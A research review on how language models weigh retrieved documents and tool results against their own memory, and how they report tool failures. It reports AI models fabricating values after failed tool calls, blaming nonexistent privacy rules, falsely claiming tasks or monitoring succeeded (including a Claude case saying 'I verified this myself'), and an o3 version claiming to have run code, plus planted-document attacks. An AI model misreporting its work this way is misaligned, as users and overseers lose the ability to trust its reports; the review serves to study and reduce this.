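For search, deference has to mean that the answer depends on the retrieved documents as a whole. Suppose nine recent pages name Lores and an old one names Chriss. A model that answers "Lores" because of the recent pages is deferring to the documents, even though it contradicts the old page and would give the same answer if any single page were missing. If it instead answers "Chriss" from memory and then cites the old page, it is not deferring, even though its answer matches its source.

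Some systems use a fixed rule when retrieved documents conflict with what the model remembers. The system in *ConflictRAG* (2026) asks the model the same question with and without the documents, and follows the documents if the answers differ. This corrects outdated memories but also repeats false claims from the documents. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) lists both changes over time and misinformation as common causes of conflict.

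### Names swapped inside a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested T5 models that they had trained to answer questions from a passage. They took questions that a model answered correctly and used software to replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, usually of the same type. For example, one question asked whom the US fought in the First World War, and in the altered passage the US declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model would answer "Taiwan" if it used the passage and "Germany" if it used its memory.

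If $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. They gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, while models trained on questions about news articles gave it in up to 75%. Many of the other answers matched neither name, and the ratio excludes these. If 20% of answers are the original and 50% are the substitute, for example, the ratio is 20 out of 70, or 29%. Larger T5 models had higher ratios than smaller ones.

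The swaps made some passages hard to follow. When Longpre and colleagues picked out the answers in a sample of altered passages themselves, they chose the intended substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answer in unaltered passages. They counted the remembered answer, "Germany", as the failure because they wanted models to follow the passage. Later studies count adopting a false answer as the failure, so two studies can score the same behaviour in opposite ways.

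### Coherent passages and competing evidence

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that the swaps could explain why models seemed to stick to remembered facts. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produces a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, details that still point to Washington.

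Xie and colleagues asked eight models to answer questions and write some background from memory. They then had ChatGPT write a complete passage supporting a different answer. In one such passage, Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and the seat of government. To make sure the remembered answers were firm, the researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

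With swapped names, the models tended to keep their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. With coherent passages, they usually switched. Xie and colleagues then mixed passages that supported the remembered answer with passages that contradicted it. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works:

| Passages that support the remembered answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
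|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

Xie and colleagues use the term "confirmation bias" for the preference for passages that support the remembered answer. Some of this preference is reasonable, because when one passage supports the remembered answer and another contradicts it, a model that trusts its memory at all has two reasons to keep that answer and one to change it. But without documents, GPT-4 answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong, so on many questions the contradicting passage could have corrected it.

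The order of the passages also affected the answers, which is hard to justify as sensible weighing of evidence. Llama2-7B favoured whichever passage came last, with a ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contradicting one did. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, and GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points. Irrelevant passages could also mislead models. Given only one irrelevant passage, Llama2-7B chose an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time, while ChatGPT usually answered that it was uncertain.

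### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the retrieved document was. They used GPT-4o to write nearly 1,300 questions from source texts on drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each model answered every question first without a document and then with an altered version of the source text.

For dosages, news figures and sports records, they multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors from 0.1 to 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction, in steps of 20 years. They changed names and places at three levels of severity. For example, "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene" (slight), "Bilgorn Grevalle" (significant) or "Blob Lawnface" (comical).

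| Model | Followed a wrong document, own answer correct | Kept own correct answer | Followed a correct document, own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

The first column is close to the displacement rate defined earlier. Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, but this appears to use a larger denominator, so it isn't comparable with the 60.8%. Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents equally often, but Claude Opus followed only about half as many wrong ones, so it was better at telling correct documents from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to use documents.

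Models followed a document less often the further its value was from their own answer. When the errors were the same size, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o did.

Confidence had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues measured it as the probability a model gave to the words of its own answer when it had no document, which they could do for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. At the lower end of this range, a model that is almost certain of its answer follows the document only about ten points less often than one with almost no confidence.

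This kind of confidence is also a poor guide to whether the model is right. GPT-4o's average probability was 0.82 for drug dosages, but it got just 57.8% of them right without a document. For sports records, its average probability was 0.50, and it got 62.8% right. Still, Wu and colleagues improved accuracy with a correction based on these probabilities.

In another test, the altered document came with four similar ones. GPT-4o then followed the wrong value 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% in the matching test with one document. Claude Opus also followed slightly fewer wrong values, but its use of correct ones fell from 90.1% to 77.8%, so the extra documents did it more harm than good.

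### Newer models and the wording of the prompt

Clearly wrong passages still mislead more recent models. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses 3,629 questions about news events, each with three passages: one with the correct answer, one with a planted false answer and one with no answer. About half of the events took place before the models' training ended, so the models might know about them. The rest took place later, and without a passage the models could answer at most 10% of those questions.

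The main prompt told the model that the passage might be incorrect and that, if it contradicted what the model knew, the model should give the answer it believed. A second prompt, "Verify", told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, but also to use it as the main basis for the answer. These are the shares of planted false answers that five models adopted:

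| Model | Earlier events, main prompt | Earlier events, "Verify" | Later events, main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |

The high rates for later events are unsurprising because the models had almost no other information to use. The rates for earlier events are more troubling. GPT-4.1-Mini could answer about 60% of those questions without a passage. Even if it adopted the planted answer on all of the other 40%, it must still have abandoned its own correct answer on about 70% of the questions it could answer alone. The same calculation for GPT-5.1 gives between 26% and 55%.

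The "Verify" prompt was meant to make models more careful, but it made all five models adopt more false answers about earlier events. A fluent invented passage can easily be relevant, sufficient and consistent. The prompt also made the models reject correct passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy with correct passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. On a question about a caucus that two members of Congress had tried to form, o4-mini declined to answer when given the correct passage but accepted the invented name when given the false one.

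Lai and Huang's "Verify" prompt combines a check with a preference for the passage, so they also tested a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 questions about the latest events, this prompt raised o4-mini's adoption rate from 82.3% to 97.3%, compared with 95.6% under "Verify". The preference for the passage therefore seems to have caused most of the rise, though the prompts also differ in other wording.

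GPT-5.1 lost 552 correct answers about earlier events when "Verify" replaced the main prompt. A prompt that gave priority to the model's own knowledge and warned of misleading passages restored 546 of them. Accuracy with correct passages stayed within one point of its level under the main prompt. But the same priority could preserve outdated answers about facts that have changed since training, and these tests hardly cover that risk.

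Gemini-3-Flash wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human checks. A second model agreed with 92% of its judgements in a sample of 200 answers, so judging errors pose little risk to findings of 30- or 50-point differences.

### Search results that are newer than the model's memory

Lai and Huang supplied the passages themselves. A model that has to search for passages may also fail to read the right page, as Luna did with PayPal.

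Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. The documents are right about these facts and the models' memory is out of date, so models should defer to the documents, and they mostly did. Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with its own web search. In a second test, Luna and six configurations of open models searched a fixed set of results. Their accuracy on open questions ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%, excluding cases where they declined to answer.

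The remaining errors were more common when models relied on snippets, the short extracts in a list of search results. In the test with fixed results, models gave an outdated answer in 6.4% of runs where they opened no page, compared with 1.3% of runs where they cited a page they had opened. For the open models on sports questions, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%. Luna relied on snippets in 53.6% of runs with its own web search, but in only 9.9% with the researchers' tools, so how much a model reads may depend heavily on the search system it uses.

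These comparisons don't prove that opening the page would have prevented the errors, but a further test gives stronger evidence that it would. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the relevant Wikipedia page itself, and none of the 50 when the same page was already in its prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. A model that gives an outdated answer after a search can therefore seem to prefer its memory when it just hasn't read the page.

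The smallest model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its prompt. In a separate test, Walters and colleagues looked for the point at which the outdated answer became the more likely one, using methods that translate a model's intermediate calculations into likely next words. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club ranked above the old one for part of the calculation, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The prompts in this test also contained a line that gave the old club, so the model may have taken its answer from that line and not from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence that the components that favour documents and those that favour memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

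Agents have even more trouble when documents contradict each other. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, gave agents factual questions with two passages that supported different answers. The agents could use tools such as web search to investigate the contradiction. An agent running GPT-5 answered 3.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when both passages supported the right answer. An agent running Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.5% and 60.0%.

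These scores are suspiciously low, since an agent that chose between the two passages at random would be right about half the time if one of them were always right. The choice of questions probably explains part of the fall, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered the same way from memory in two formats, whether or not that answer was correct. Scoring by matching text may also have rejected good answers. The results show that contradictory passages cause serious trouble, but are a poor measure of how well agents choose between them.

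### Citations and causes

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal influence on the statement. Search systems often cite their sources, and readers may assume that these citations are faithful.

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that contains this fact. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have already known the answer and looked for a page that matched, which is called post-rationalization. The reply is identical in both cases. Some systems post-rationalize by design, writing the answer first and searching for supporting documents afterwards.

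Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model first answered questions from five retrieved passages. They then took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and ran the question again. If the model repeated the phrase, they checked whether it now cited the document they had added it to.

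The model cited a document for a bare phrase at its end in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had considered the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else. Such a phrase is not a reason to cite a document, so the model was probably matching words in many of these cases.

The model may have answered from memory less than 57% of the time. It could have read the answer in the original page, which was still available, and then cited another page with the same words. The 57% figure also applies to documents that the researchers had altered to attract citations, so ordinary citations may be faithful more often.

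A more direct test is to remove a document and measure the effect on the answer. *CiteShade* (2026) uses this test on attacks in which a planted document is meant to cause a wrong answer while the model cites a different source. In successful attacks that worked through the document's content, the planted document always influenced the answer most. Removing it made the wrong answer very roughly 50 to 120 times less likely, while removing any other document made almost no difference.

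The citations alone were a less accurate guide to what influenced the answers. In 32 cases across three kinds of attack, the model gave a wrong answer and cited the source the attacker wanted. The planted document was the main cause of the answer in only 15 of these cases. In at least seven of the others, the cited source had the greatest influence, so the citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

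*Bridge Evidence* (2026) extends the removal test to agents that search several times. It deletes one of the ten documents in a list of search results and reruns the agent from that point, with all earlier steps unchanged. This can detect a document that matters even though it doesn't contain the answer, for example because it supplies a name for the next search.

Removing one document at a time can fail to show that a model's answer depends on the retrieved documents when several of them contain the same fact. Changing the fact in all of them would be a better test, though the model might still reject the altered documents because they look wrong.

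A citation is easier to judge when the cited page contradicts the answer, because the model can hardly have taken the answer from that page. Walters and colleagues call such citations unfaithful, although by Wallat and colleagues' definitions they are incorrect. When models gave an outdated answer to an open question that asked for a source, 27 of 33 citations for the answer led to a page that contradicted it, compared with 6 of 694 when the answer was current. Opening the cited page is therefore a useful check for outdated answers, though it would not have helped with PayPal, where the cited article was also out of date.

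Checking each citation also can't reveal which documents the search left out. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that a report can cite its sources correctly and still mislead, because an agent chooses its searches as it goes and may collect an unrepresentative set of sources. An agent that searches only for evidence of a drug's benefits could accurately report every study it finds and base its answer on those studies, but the reader wouldn't learn about the trials that found no benefit.

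## What models report when a tool returns nothing usable

A model that calls the right tool but gets no valid value back has no answer to defer to, so it must either report that or supply a value itself. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, in this situation and found that 14.1% of its replies were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool signalled an error, but 45.3% were when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

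### An unreadable bank balance

In their example, a user asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the account service returns `{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}`. The status field reads "ok", but the value is garbage. The model could reply in several ways:

| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." |
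| Invented value | "The current balance is $4,182.30." |
| Relayed value | "The current balance is #Zx!!." |
| Refusal with a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances." |

The refusal is false because the tool's description includes exactly that lookup. Sethi and colleagues separately label replies that pass on the value with a warning, but only one of 5,111 replies received that label.

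A model that honestly reports the failure can still defer fully to its tools, because it would have given a real balance if the service had returned one. A model that relays "#Zx!!" also defers, but mechanically, as a direct read-out would. Only the invented balance has no basis in the result. Sethi and colleagues nevertheless count both invented and relayed values as fabrication, so their rates measure misreporting rather than a lack of deference.

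If $N$ is the number of failed-tool trials, $N_F$ the number of fabrications and $N_U$ the number of refusals with a false reason, then

$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{N_F}{N}, \qquad \text{dishonest rate} = \frac{N_F + N_U}{N}$$

### Eight ways for a tool to fail

The benchmark has 1,024 questions, covering 16 fictional company systems and eight types of failure. Each question asks for an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as the stock of a product or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. The software forced the model to call the tool and let it call again for two more turns, but every call returned the same unusable result.

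The main analysis uses 688 of these items. In the other 336, the question asked for something outside the tool's described purpose, so a model could truthfully refuse on those grounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which labelled the replies, sometimes marked such refusals as false. A person checked ten of these labels and judged all ten wrong.

The table gives the dishonest rate for each type of failure, with 86 items per type. The neutral prompt contained no instruction about tool output. The deployment prompt, written like a company's instructions, told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

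| What came back | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *Status "ok"* | | |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| *Status "error"* | | |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
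| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

With the deployment prompt, 97 of the 688 replies (14.1%) were dishonest. Of these, 96 were fabrications and one was a refusal with a false reason. Redacted results alone produced 39 of the 97. The overall rate therefore depends on the benchmark using each type of failure equally often, and a company whose tools often time out but rarely redact anything would see a much lower rate.

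For redacted values, Sethi and colleagues don't give separate rates for answers that relay the redaction and answers that invent a value. "The balance is [REDACTED]" is a poor answer but will mislead few people, whereas an invented balance could mislead anyone. Relayed values probably make up a good part of the total, because the failures with the highest rates were redaction and corruption, which both leave something in the answer field that a model can relay.

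Most of the results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Sethi and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with some of the prompts. Switching from the neutral to the deployment prompt raised the fabrication rate by 17.5 percentage points for Flash-Lite, 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller models fabricated more often overall. A judge model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels, and one person checked a sample of 30. The judge and the person agreed on 94.4% of the sampled items that belonged to the main analysis.

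### Is the error signal what matters?

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals its failure. Their table suggests that something else matters too. When text was cut off before the value, the status was still "ok", yet the rate was 3.5%, much closer to the rate for signalled errors than to the 45.3% for redaction. The signalled errors also differed from redaction in that they contained nothing that looked like a value. To isolate the effect of the signal, an experimenter could leave "[REDACTED]" in the answer field and change only the status from "ok" to "error".

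Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, came close to separating the effect of an error signal from the effect of having some content to build on. They gave four agents multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, then made chosen tool calls fail. In one experiment they kept the failing call the same and varied only what it returned. Misleading partial data led to a fabricated answer in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in about 20%, and an explicit denial in 16.0%. Adding an error signal to an empty result thus lowered the fabrication rate by about four percentage points, while giving the agent some content to build on raised it by about 15.

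In their main experiment, partial data was also the worst of nine types of fault, with fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs. One agent had to add up revenue from a table but received only half of the rows. It reported a total of 32,000 dollars "across all rows", when the correct total was 48,750. The 38.3% is much higher than the 3.5% that Sethi and colleagues found for truncated text, but their truncation removed the requested value itself, so the gap was visible. An agent that receives half of a table can still add up the remaining rows and get a total.

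Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases in which an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data. In 91% of the runs in which a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. These faults persisted, so more retries would not have repaired the data, but checking it against the number of rows in the database might have exposed the problem. When agents had to act without written reasoning, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%.

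An agent that receives only half a table and adds it up is deferring too much to the tool result, as in the experiments with corrupted results, although here every row it received was correct.

### Misreporting after a visible error

A visible error doesn't guarantee an honest report. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents gave fabricated answers in 14.7% of runs with a timeout and 15.3% of runs in which the operating system refused access to a file. These figures are higher than the zero that Sethi and colleagues found partly because the tasks offered other routes to the answer, so an agent that hit an error could look elsewhere and make a mistake there. The "fabricated" label also covers any wrong value, including errors that the agent might have made without a fault. Agents still gave honest reports in 78.1% of the runs with refused access.

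*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed these complications by showing models a request and the record of a tool call that had already failed. The failures included missing attachments and crashed test programs. A reply counted as a false success if it claimed that the blocked action had worked, for example that the tests had passed. Human raters scored all 3,600 replies.

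With an ordinary prompt, the six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. An instruction to be open about limitations lowered this to 9.3%. A structured report with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action lowered it to 0.8%.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Transparency instruction | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
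| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Pressure in the requests may explain why the rate was 22.8% here but zero in Sethi and colleagues' work. Four-fifths of the requests put some kind of pressure on the model, such as demanding a choice between options or pushing it to conceal the failure. For Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3, the rate was 85.0% on the forced choices and near zero when the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. The five kinds of request were equally common and the three models averaged 28.5% overall, so the rate for concealment requests was at most 57.5%.

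Where the studies overlap, they agree that models given a plain request and a clear error message seldom claim success. Pressured requests are a different problem, because a model that hides a failure when asked to is partly following instructions. Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for each kind of pressure, so the wording alone may not explain the differences in results.

### Declaring OK or FAILED

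Sethi and colleagues reduced the dishonest rate to 0.87% by adding a three-sentence instruction to the deployment prompt. The model had to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer. It had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had returned no usable value, and the instruction gave examples such as error messages, null or empty results, placeholders for redacted values, garbled text and data in the wrong format.

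They compared it with two instructions that asked the model to check the result but gave it no named alternative to answering:

| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Added an instruction to check the result | 6.54% |
| Replaced the instruction to use the tool's value with one to check it | 4.51% |
| Added the OK or FAILED declaration | 0.87% |

With the declaration, 92 dishonest replies became honest and one honest reply became dishonest, which left six.

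Sethi and colleagues argue that the lack of a named failure state matters more than the instruction to base the answer on the tool's value, although a model that takes the instruction literally may report whatever is in the answer field. With the instruction removed, 10.2% of replies were still dishonest, and a more strongly worded version gave 12.1%, which is lower than the original. Replacing the instruction with a check worked only about two points better than keeping it and adding a check, and the order of the two changed under another test procedure. Declaring a failure state nearly eliminated dishonesty, even with the original instruction still in place.

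The argument is persuasive for Gemini 2.5 Flash but weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and gpt-oss-20b. Those two models' fabrication rates rose by more than 15 points with the deployment prompt, so the instruction to use the tool's value clearly made them fabricate much more often.

The declaration also combines several changes. It names a failure state, makes the model assess the result before writing an answer, and supplies a list of failures that closely matches the types in the benchmark. A model that has just written FAILED is unlikely to continue with a balance. The list may also matter, because with it the model doesn't have to infer that a redacted placeholder is not a value. Testing the status line without the list would show how much each part contributes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their structured report, which also has a status field.

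Neither study tested whether these formats make models reject good results. Every result in both benchmarks was unusable, so a model that always declared failure would get a perfect score. A developer who adopts the declaration should also test it on calls that succeed.

The declaration worked in prompts that developers already use. Sethi and colleagues audited nine frameworks for building agents and found that none of their standard prompts specified what a model should do when a tool fails. They tested the declaration in three of these prompts. With CrewAI's prompt, it lowered the dishonest rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the fictional systems that they had held out while choosing the remedy. Across all the systems, it lowered the rate from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents' prompt.

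Software can also read the status line. When the model declared FAILED, the rest of its reply was an honest report more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated an answer nearly half the time, so a developer could hold back any reply without the line.

However, a declaration can only help if the model notices that something is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues tried a simpler instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when file access was refused, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was incomplete. An agent that doesn't notice that a table is incomplete would presumably still declare OK.

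### Refusals that blame a policy

Refusals with a false reason were rare in Sethi and colleagues' main analysis, at no more than 1.7% with any prompt. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, found that they become more common when a tool reports success but returns an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar code or a fragment of a record. The study tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama models with simulated business tools.

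With a neutral prompt, models blamed a nonexistent restriction in only one of 396 valid replies. When Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information, they did so in 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. One model, asked for a clause in a contract, replied that it was "not available due to privacy and data security concerns", although the tool had simply failed to return it.

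The added line gives the model some reason to think about confidentiality, but the reply falsely claims that a restriction caused the failure. That claim could do practical harm, because the user may stop asking and the operator may mistake a broken database connection for a working privacy rule.

Singh also reports that 56.6% of replies under the neutral prompt were fabrications, but this isn't comparable with the rates above. One example is a reply that there "is no profile data available" for a user, which Singh counts as fabrication because the model presents a failed lookup as a finding. After an empty list, though, many people would consider that reply fair, since databases commonly return an empty list when no record matches. If a tool returns the same output for "no such record" and "the lookup failed", the model can't tell which happened.

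### False claims of success in longer tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim to have finished a task when the state of the simulated system shows they haven't. In simulated customer service tests where only the agent could act on the system, agents made this false claim in 45 to 48% of failed tasks. In a telecoms test where the customer could also act, they did so in 3%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 14.1% because they are shares of failed tasks, and a task can fail without any tool failing.

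Language models acting as judges were poor at spotting these claims. In the customer-service tests, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The judges relied on signs such as a confident closing message.

### The killed command and other single cases

The following cases come from practice. They show that a failure occurs and sometimes how, but none of them gives a rate.

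*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes an incident in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On 11 July 2026, the agent ran a script that sent a series of queries to an online service. The first two, A1 and A2, appeared to succeed, and their results showed in the terminal. The system then killed the script for running too long, before it had saved anything. When a session grows long, Claude Code condenses its history into a summary, a step called compaction. The summary recorded A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results, but omitted that the script had been killed. A new session, running an older model, was given the summary and treated both results as confirmed.

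The output file contained only 11 failed queries, and the paper does not explain how this fits with the two successes in the terminal. The values may have been genuine, in which case the false claim was that the queries had been completed and saved. The incident also shows how a reported failure can be lost between sessions. The terminal had reported exit code 143, which means that something had terminated the program, but the next session received only the summary. The evidence is one user's account of one incident, with three loosely similar cases from the same two days.

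Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains two cases tagged as fabrication, which staff picked by hand from a sample of about 5,600 sessions.

In one case, a user asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and fix any failures in their automatic tests. Claude repeatedly reported that it was monitoring them, but at times no monitoring process was running, and at other times the process was querying the wrong interface and missing failures. The user kept finding failed tests that Claude should have flagged. A monitor that has stopped sends no error message, so it looks the same as a working monitor that has found no failures. Claude wrote itself a note about the problem and then broke its own rule. It admitted that it wasn't monitoring when asked directly.

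In the other, a researcher wanted to know which model had written a set of transcripts. Claude sent a sub-agent to look up a particular run. The sub-agent couldn't settle the question from the run's records and guessed Claude Opus 4.7, with a caveat that the lookup had failed. That caveat was the usable part of the result, but Claude left it out. After checking some side details, Claude told the researcher, "I verified this myself." The transcripts came from Claude Haiku 4.5, as the accompanying notes had stated.

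Anthropic nevertheless considers Opus 4.8 much more honest than its predecessor in this kind of work. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also discussed misrepresented tool results.

A model can also report a result without having called a tool. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the AI research organisation Transluce in April 2025, found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run Python code although it had no tool for doing so. In some conversations it said that it had used a laptop. When asked for a large prime number, it claimed to have generated and tested one. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, it said it had made a copying error. Transluce was searching for such false claims, so its examples do not show how often they occurred in normal use.

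Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, withheld a necessary tool and asked models whether they had the right tools for the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised that a tool was missing in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in 6%. The question prompted both models to check, and users rarely ask it before relying on an answer.

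## When a model should defer, and methods that change how much it does

When a tool result conflicts with a model's own answer, the model should follow whichever is more likely to be right. For calculations this usually means deferring to the interpreter, but the model's own answer can be the better choice if the program is faulty or the tool is broken. Researchers have tried to get models to follow this rule more closely using confidence scores, prompts, labels and training. Most of these methods produce gains of a few percentage points, and some make models reject correct tool results as well as wrong ones.

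### The case for always deferring

The simplest policy is to defer every time, as a direct read-out does. The argument for it is that models make arithmetic slips that interpreters don't, so when the two disagree, the model is probably wrong. This assumes that the interpreter runs a program more reliably than the model can work through it, that the program answers the question, and that the tool returns what it computed.

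There is good evidence that the interpreter runs programs more reliably than the model does. Earlier comparisons of prose reasoning with code had changed both the form of the reasoning and whether the model or the interpreter did the computing. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two by adding a condition in which the model wrote a Python program and worked out its output itself. In the other conditions, the model either reasoned in words or wrote a program that Python ran. Both code conditions used the same programs. The 1,113 problems covered 40 tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks, and six models attempted each problem three times.

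Models answered correctly 17.2% of the time when they reasoned in words, 17.4% when they wrote a program and simulated running it, and 48.8% when Python ran the program. The 0.15-point difference between the first two could easily be chance. Tong and colleagues also had models translate their programs back into prose and answer from that. The translations helped about as much as the models' original prose reasoning, which suggests that the programs contained much the same ideas as the prose. The benefit came from having Python do the computing, and execution kept its large lead as the problems got harder.

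The same experiment undermines the assumption that the program answers the question. Running the program failed to give the right answer in 51.2% of cases, either because the program crashed or because it returned something wrong. To see whether deferring was still worthwhile, let $C$ be the event that running the program gives the right answer. Let $e$ be the chance that the model's simulation is wrong when $C$ occurs, and $r$ the chance that the simulation is right when $C$ doesn't occur. Then

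$$\text{accuracy when run} - \text{accuracy when simulated} = P(C)\,e - P(\text{not } C)\,r$$

The first product was 33.08% and the second 1.61%. Dividing the first by the 48.8% of cases in which the program worked gives an $e$ of about 68%, so the models usually failed to work out the output of a correct program. Dividing the second by the remaining 51.2% gives an $r$ of about 3%. When only one of the two answers was right, it was Python's about 95% of the time, so deferring was a much better policy even though the executed result was wrong more than half the time.

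These figures come from algorithmic tasks that suit Python and from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tong and colleagues report that the results generally held for stronger models on a smaller set of problems. The advantage is smaller on easier tasks, because the 14 models in the corrupted-interpreter experiment solved 85.3% of single calculations without a tool.

In that experiment the tool didn't return what it had computed, so a model that always deferred would have got every calculation wrong, however good its programs were.

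### The rule and a worked example

Suppose that a conflict has occurred. Let $p$ be the probability that the tool result is right and $q$ the probability that the prior answer is right. A question with one correct answer allows at most one of them to be right, so $p + q$ cannot exceed 1. Following the tool succeeds with probability $p$ and keeping the prior answer succeeds with probability $q$, so the model should defer when

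$$p > q$$

Both probabilities can be below one half. If $p$ is 0.3 and $q$ is 0.1, the tool result is the better choice, but both answers are probably wrong, so the model should warn the user or check further.

Suppose a model is again multiplying 37 by 43. Its programs for such products print the right number 99% of the time, its own working is right 86% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The tool is then right and the model's own working wrong on 0.99 × 0.14, or 13.9%, of problems, while the reverse is true on 0.01 × 0.86, or 0.9%. When the two disagree, the tool is therefore about 16 times as likely to be right, so a model that got 1581 by hand should accept a printed 1591.

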